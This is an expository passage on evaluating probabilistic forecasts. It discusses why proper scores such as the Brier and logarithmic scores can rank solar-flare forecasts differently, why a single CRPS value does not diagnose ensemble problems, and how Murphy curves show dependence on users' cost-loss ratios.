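A single proper score is useful for a contest or an automatic tuning procedure because it ranks forecasts without further judgement, and forecasters can't improve their expected score by issuing a forecast they don't believe. If evaluators name the score in advance, they also can't pick whichever diagnostic favours their own method. With ten diagnostics and two similar forecasts, each forecast will probably score better on at least one.

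However, proper scores can disagree. The Korean solar-flare forecasts beat Dublin's on the Brier score but lose to them on the logarithmic score. This happens because, as Dimitriadis and colleagues explain, every proper score for a yes-or-no event is a weighted average of the elementary scores, so choosing a score means choosing how much weight to give each cost-loss ratio. The Brier score weights them all equally. The logarithmic score gives much more weight to ratios near 0 and 1, so a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty that no later forecasts can offset. The economist Reinhard Selten objected to treating such a forecast as "an unforgivable sin".

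A single score also doesn't show a developer what to fix. A CRPS of 0.634 in the five-forecast table could come from a well-centred ensemble that is far too narrow or from a biased one with the right spread, and the two need different corrections.

The two approaches can be combined by ranking forecasts with one proper score, chosen beforehand, and using the diagnostics to explain the ranking. When users' costs are known, evaluators should rank forecasts by users' average expense instead. When they aren't, Murphy curves show whether the ranking depends on those costs. If the curves cross, no single ranking is right for all users, and the evaluator should report the range of cost-loss ratios for which each forecast is better.
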